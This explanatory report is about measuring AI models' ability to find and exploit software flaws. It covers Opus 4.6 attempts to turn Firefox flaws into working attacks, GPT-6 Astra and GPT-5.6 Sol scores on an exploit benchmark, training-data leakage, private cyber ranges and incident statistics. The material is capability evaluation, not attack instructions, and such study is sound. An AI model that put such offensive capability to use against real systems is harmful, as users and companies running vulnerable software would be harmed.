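A model that finds a flaw may not be able to exploit it. When Ben Asher and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to turn the reported flaws into working attacks, it succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts. Even those attacks worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections.

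### Old software and the attacker's training data

Giving every AI system the same old version of the software avoids depletion, and old versions of Firefox are easy to get. But Mozilla has since published fixes for many of their flaws, and AI developers train new models on text and code from the internet, so a newer model may have learned about those flaws before the test.

Before the first Firefox round, Ben Asher and colleagues found that their previous benchmark had become too easy, so they asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce known flaws in old versions of Firefox. It reproduced a high percentage, but they couldn't tell how many had been in its training data. They switched to the current version, where any new flaw would not yet be public. This removed the doubt about the training data, but the current version changes as flaws are repaired, so successive rounds don't test the same software.

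OpenAI's published results give some idea of how much the age of the flaws matters. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which the security company MindFort describes as a set of 20 serious flaws in 13 past releases of the Chrome browser. OpenAI also made a version with flaws from June to August 2026, partly out of concern about leakage. The security company Penligent lists the scores for two models.

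| Model | Original flaws | Flaws from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Both models scored far lower on the recent flaws, with drops of 67 and 61 percentage points. Leakage could explain much of this, but the recent flaws may also be harder. By that summer, AI searches had probably led to fixes for many of the easier flaws in Chrome, whose developers fixed a record 429 in June alone. These scores can't separate the effects of leakage and difficulty.

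GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 21.5 points on the original flaws and by 27.5 points on the recent ones. If its lead had come mainly from having seen the old fixes, it should have shrunk on flaws too recent for most training data. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems to be a real improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do against current software. The score also doesn't show how far the model's ability might exceed what the benchmark can measure.

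A tester could measure leakage more directly with two models whose training data end on different dates. Fixes published between those dates could be in the newer model's data but not in the older one's. Suppose the newer model leads by 20 points on flaws fixed before both dates and on flaws fixed after both, but by 30 points on flaws fixed in between. Leakage would probably explain the extra 10 points, unless the flaws fixed in between suit the newer model for some other reason.

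Private ranges are not completely safe from this problem. Zero Energy's software has only the updates available before September 2026. As software makers publish fixes for flaws that remain open on the range, later models may learn about those flaws in training. The range would become easier each year without any change to it. AISI could run an older model, whose training data stay the same, alongside each new one. If the older model's results hold steady while newer models improve, the range hasn't changed, but some of the improvement may still come from newly published flaws.

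### What incident statistics can add

Records of real break-ins cover networks that no tester designed, with their own staff and unfinished repairs. They also include attacks in which people used AI, whereas AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker.

The number of break-ins is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, and AI can change both. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year and 5% succeed, for 50 break-ins. AI then reduces the effort each attempt takes, so attackers make 4,000 a year and 2% succeed, for 80 break-ins. Break-ins have risen by 60%, although each attempt is less than half as likely to succeed.

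Even a record of every attempt would not isolate the attackers' skill, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have left a serious flaw open, and attacks succeed 30% of the time against them and 1% against the rest. Attackers who can tell which companies are vulnerable will attack only those and succeed 30% of the time. If half of the 200 then fix the flaw, attackers can concentrate on the other half and still succeed 30% of the time, even though the success rate against randomly chosen companies would fall from 6.8% to 3.9%.

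Publishing a fix can attract attacks because it reveals where the flaw was. Mozilla therefore keeps the details of fixed flaws private until most users have updated. If break-ins rise after a fix is published, the increase may be entirely at companies that were slow to install it.

The kinds of flaw available to attackers are changing too. Google found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). Break-ins could therefore become more serious without becoming more frequent. But if defenders find these flaws first and fix them quickly, incident statistics may not change.

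Comparing companies in the same month helps, because they face roughly the same attackers. If companies with a fix installed suffer fewer break-ins than those without it, the fix probably protects them, though companies that update promptly also tend to be careful in other ways.

AISI also plans to track how well AI performs in authorized attacks on real systems. In such a program, testers could choose target companies at random and record every failure, which criminals don't do. The companies would fix whatever the testers found, so the next round would have to test different companies to avoid measuring the effect of those repairs.
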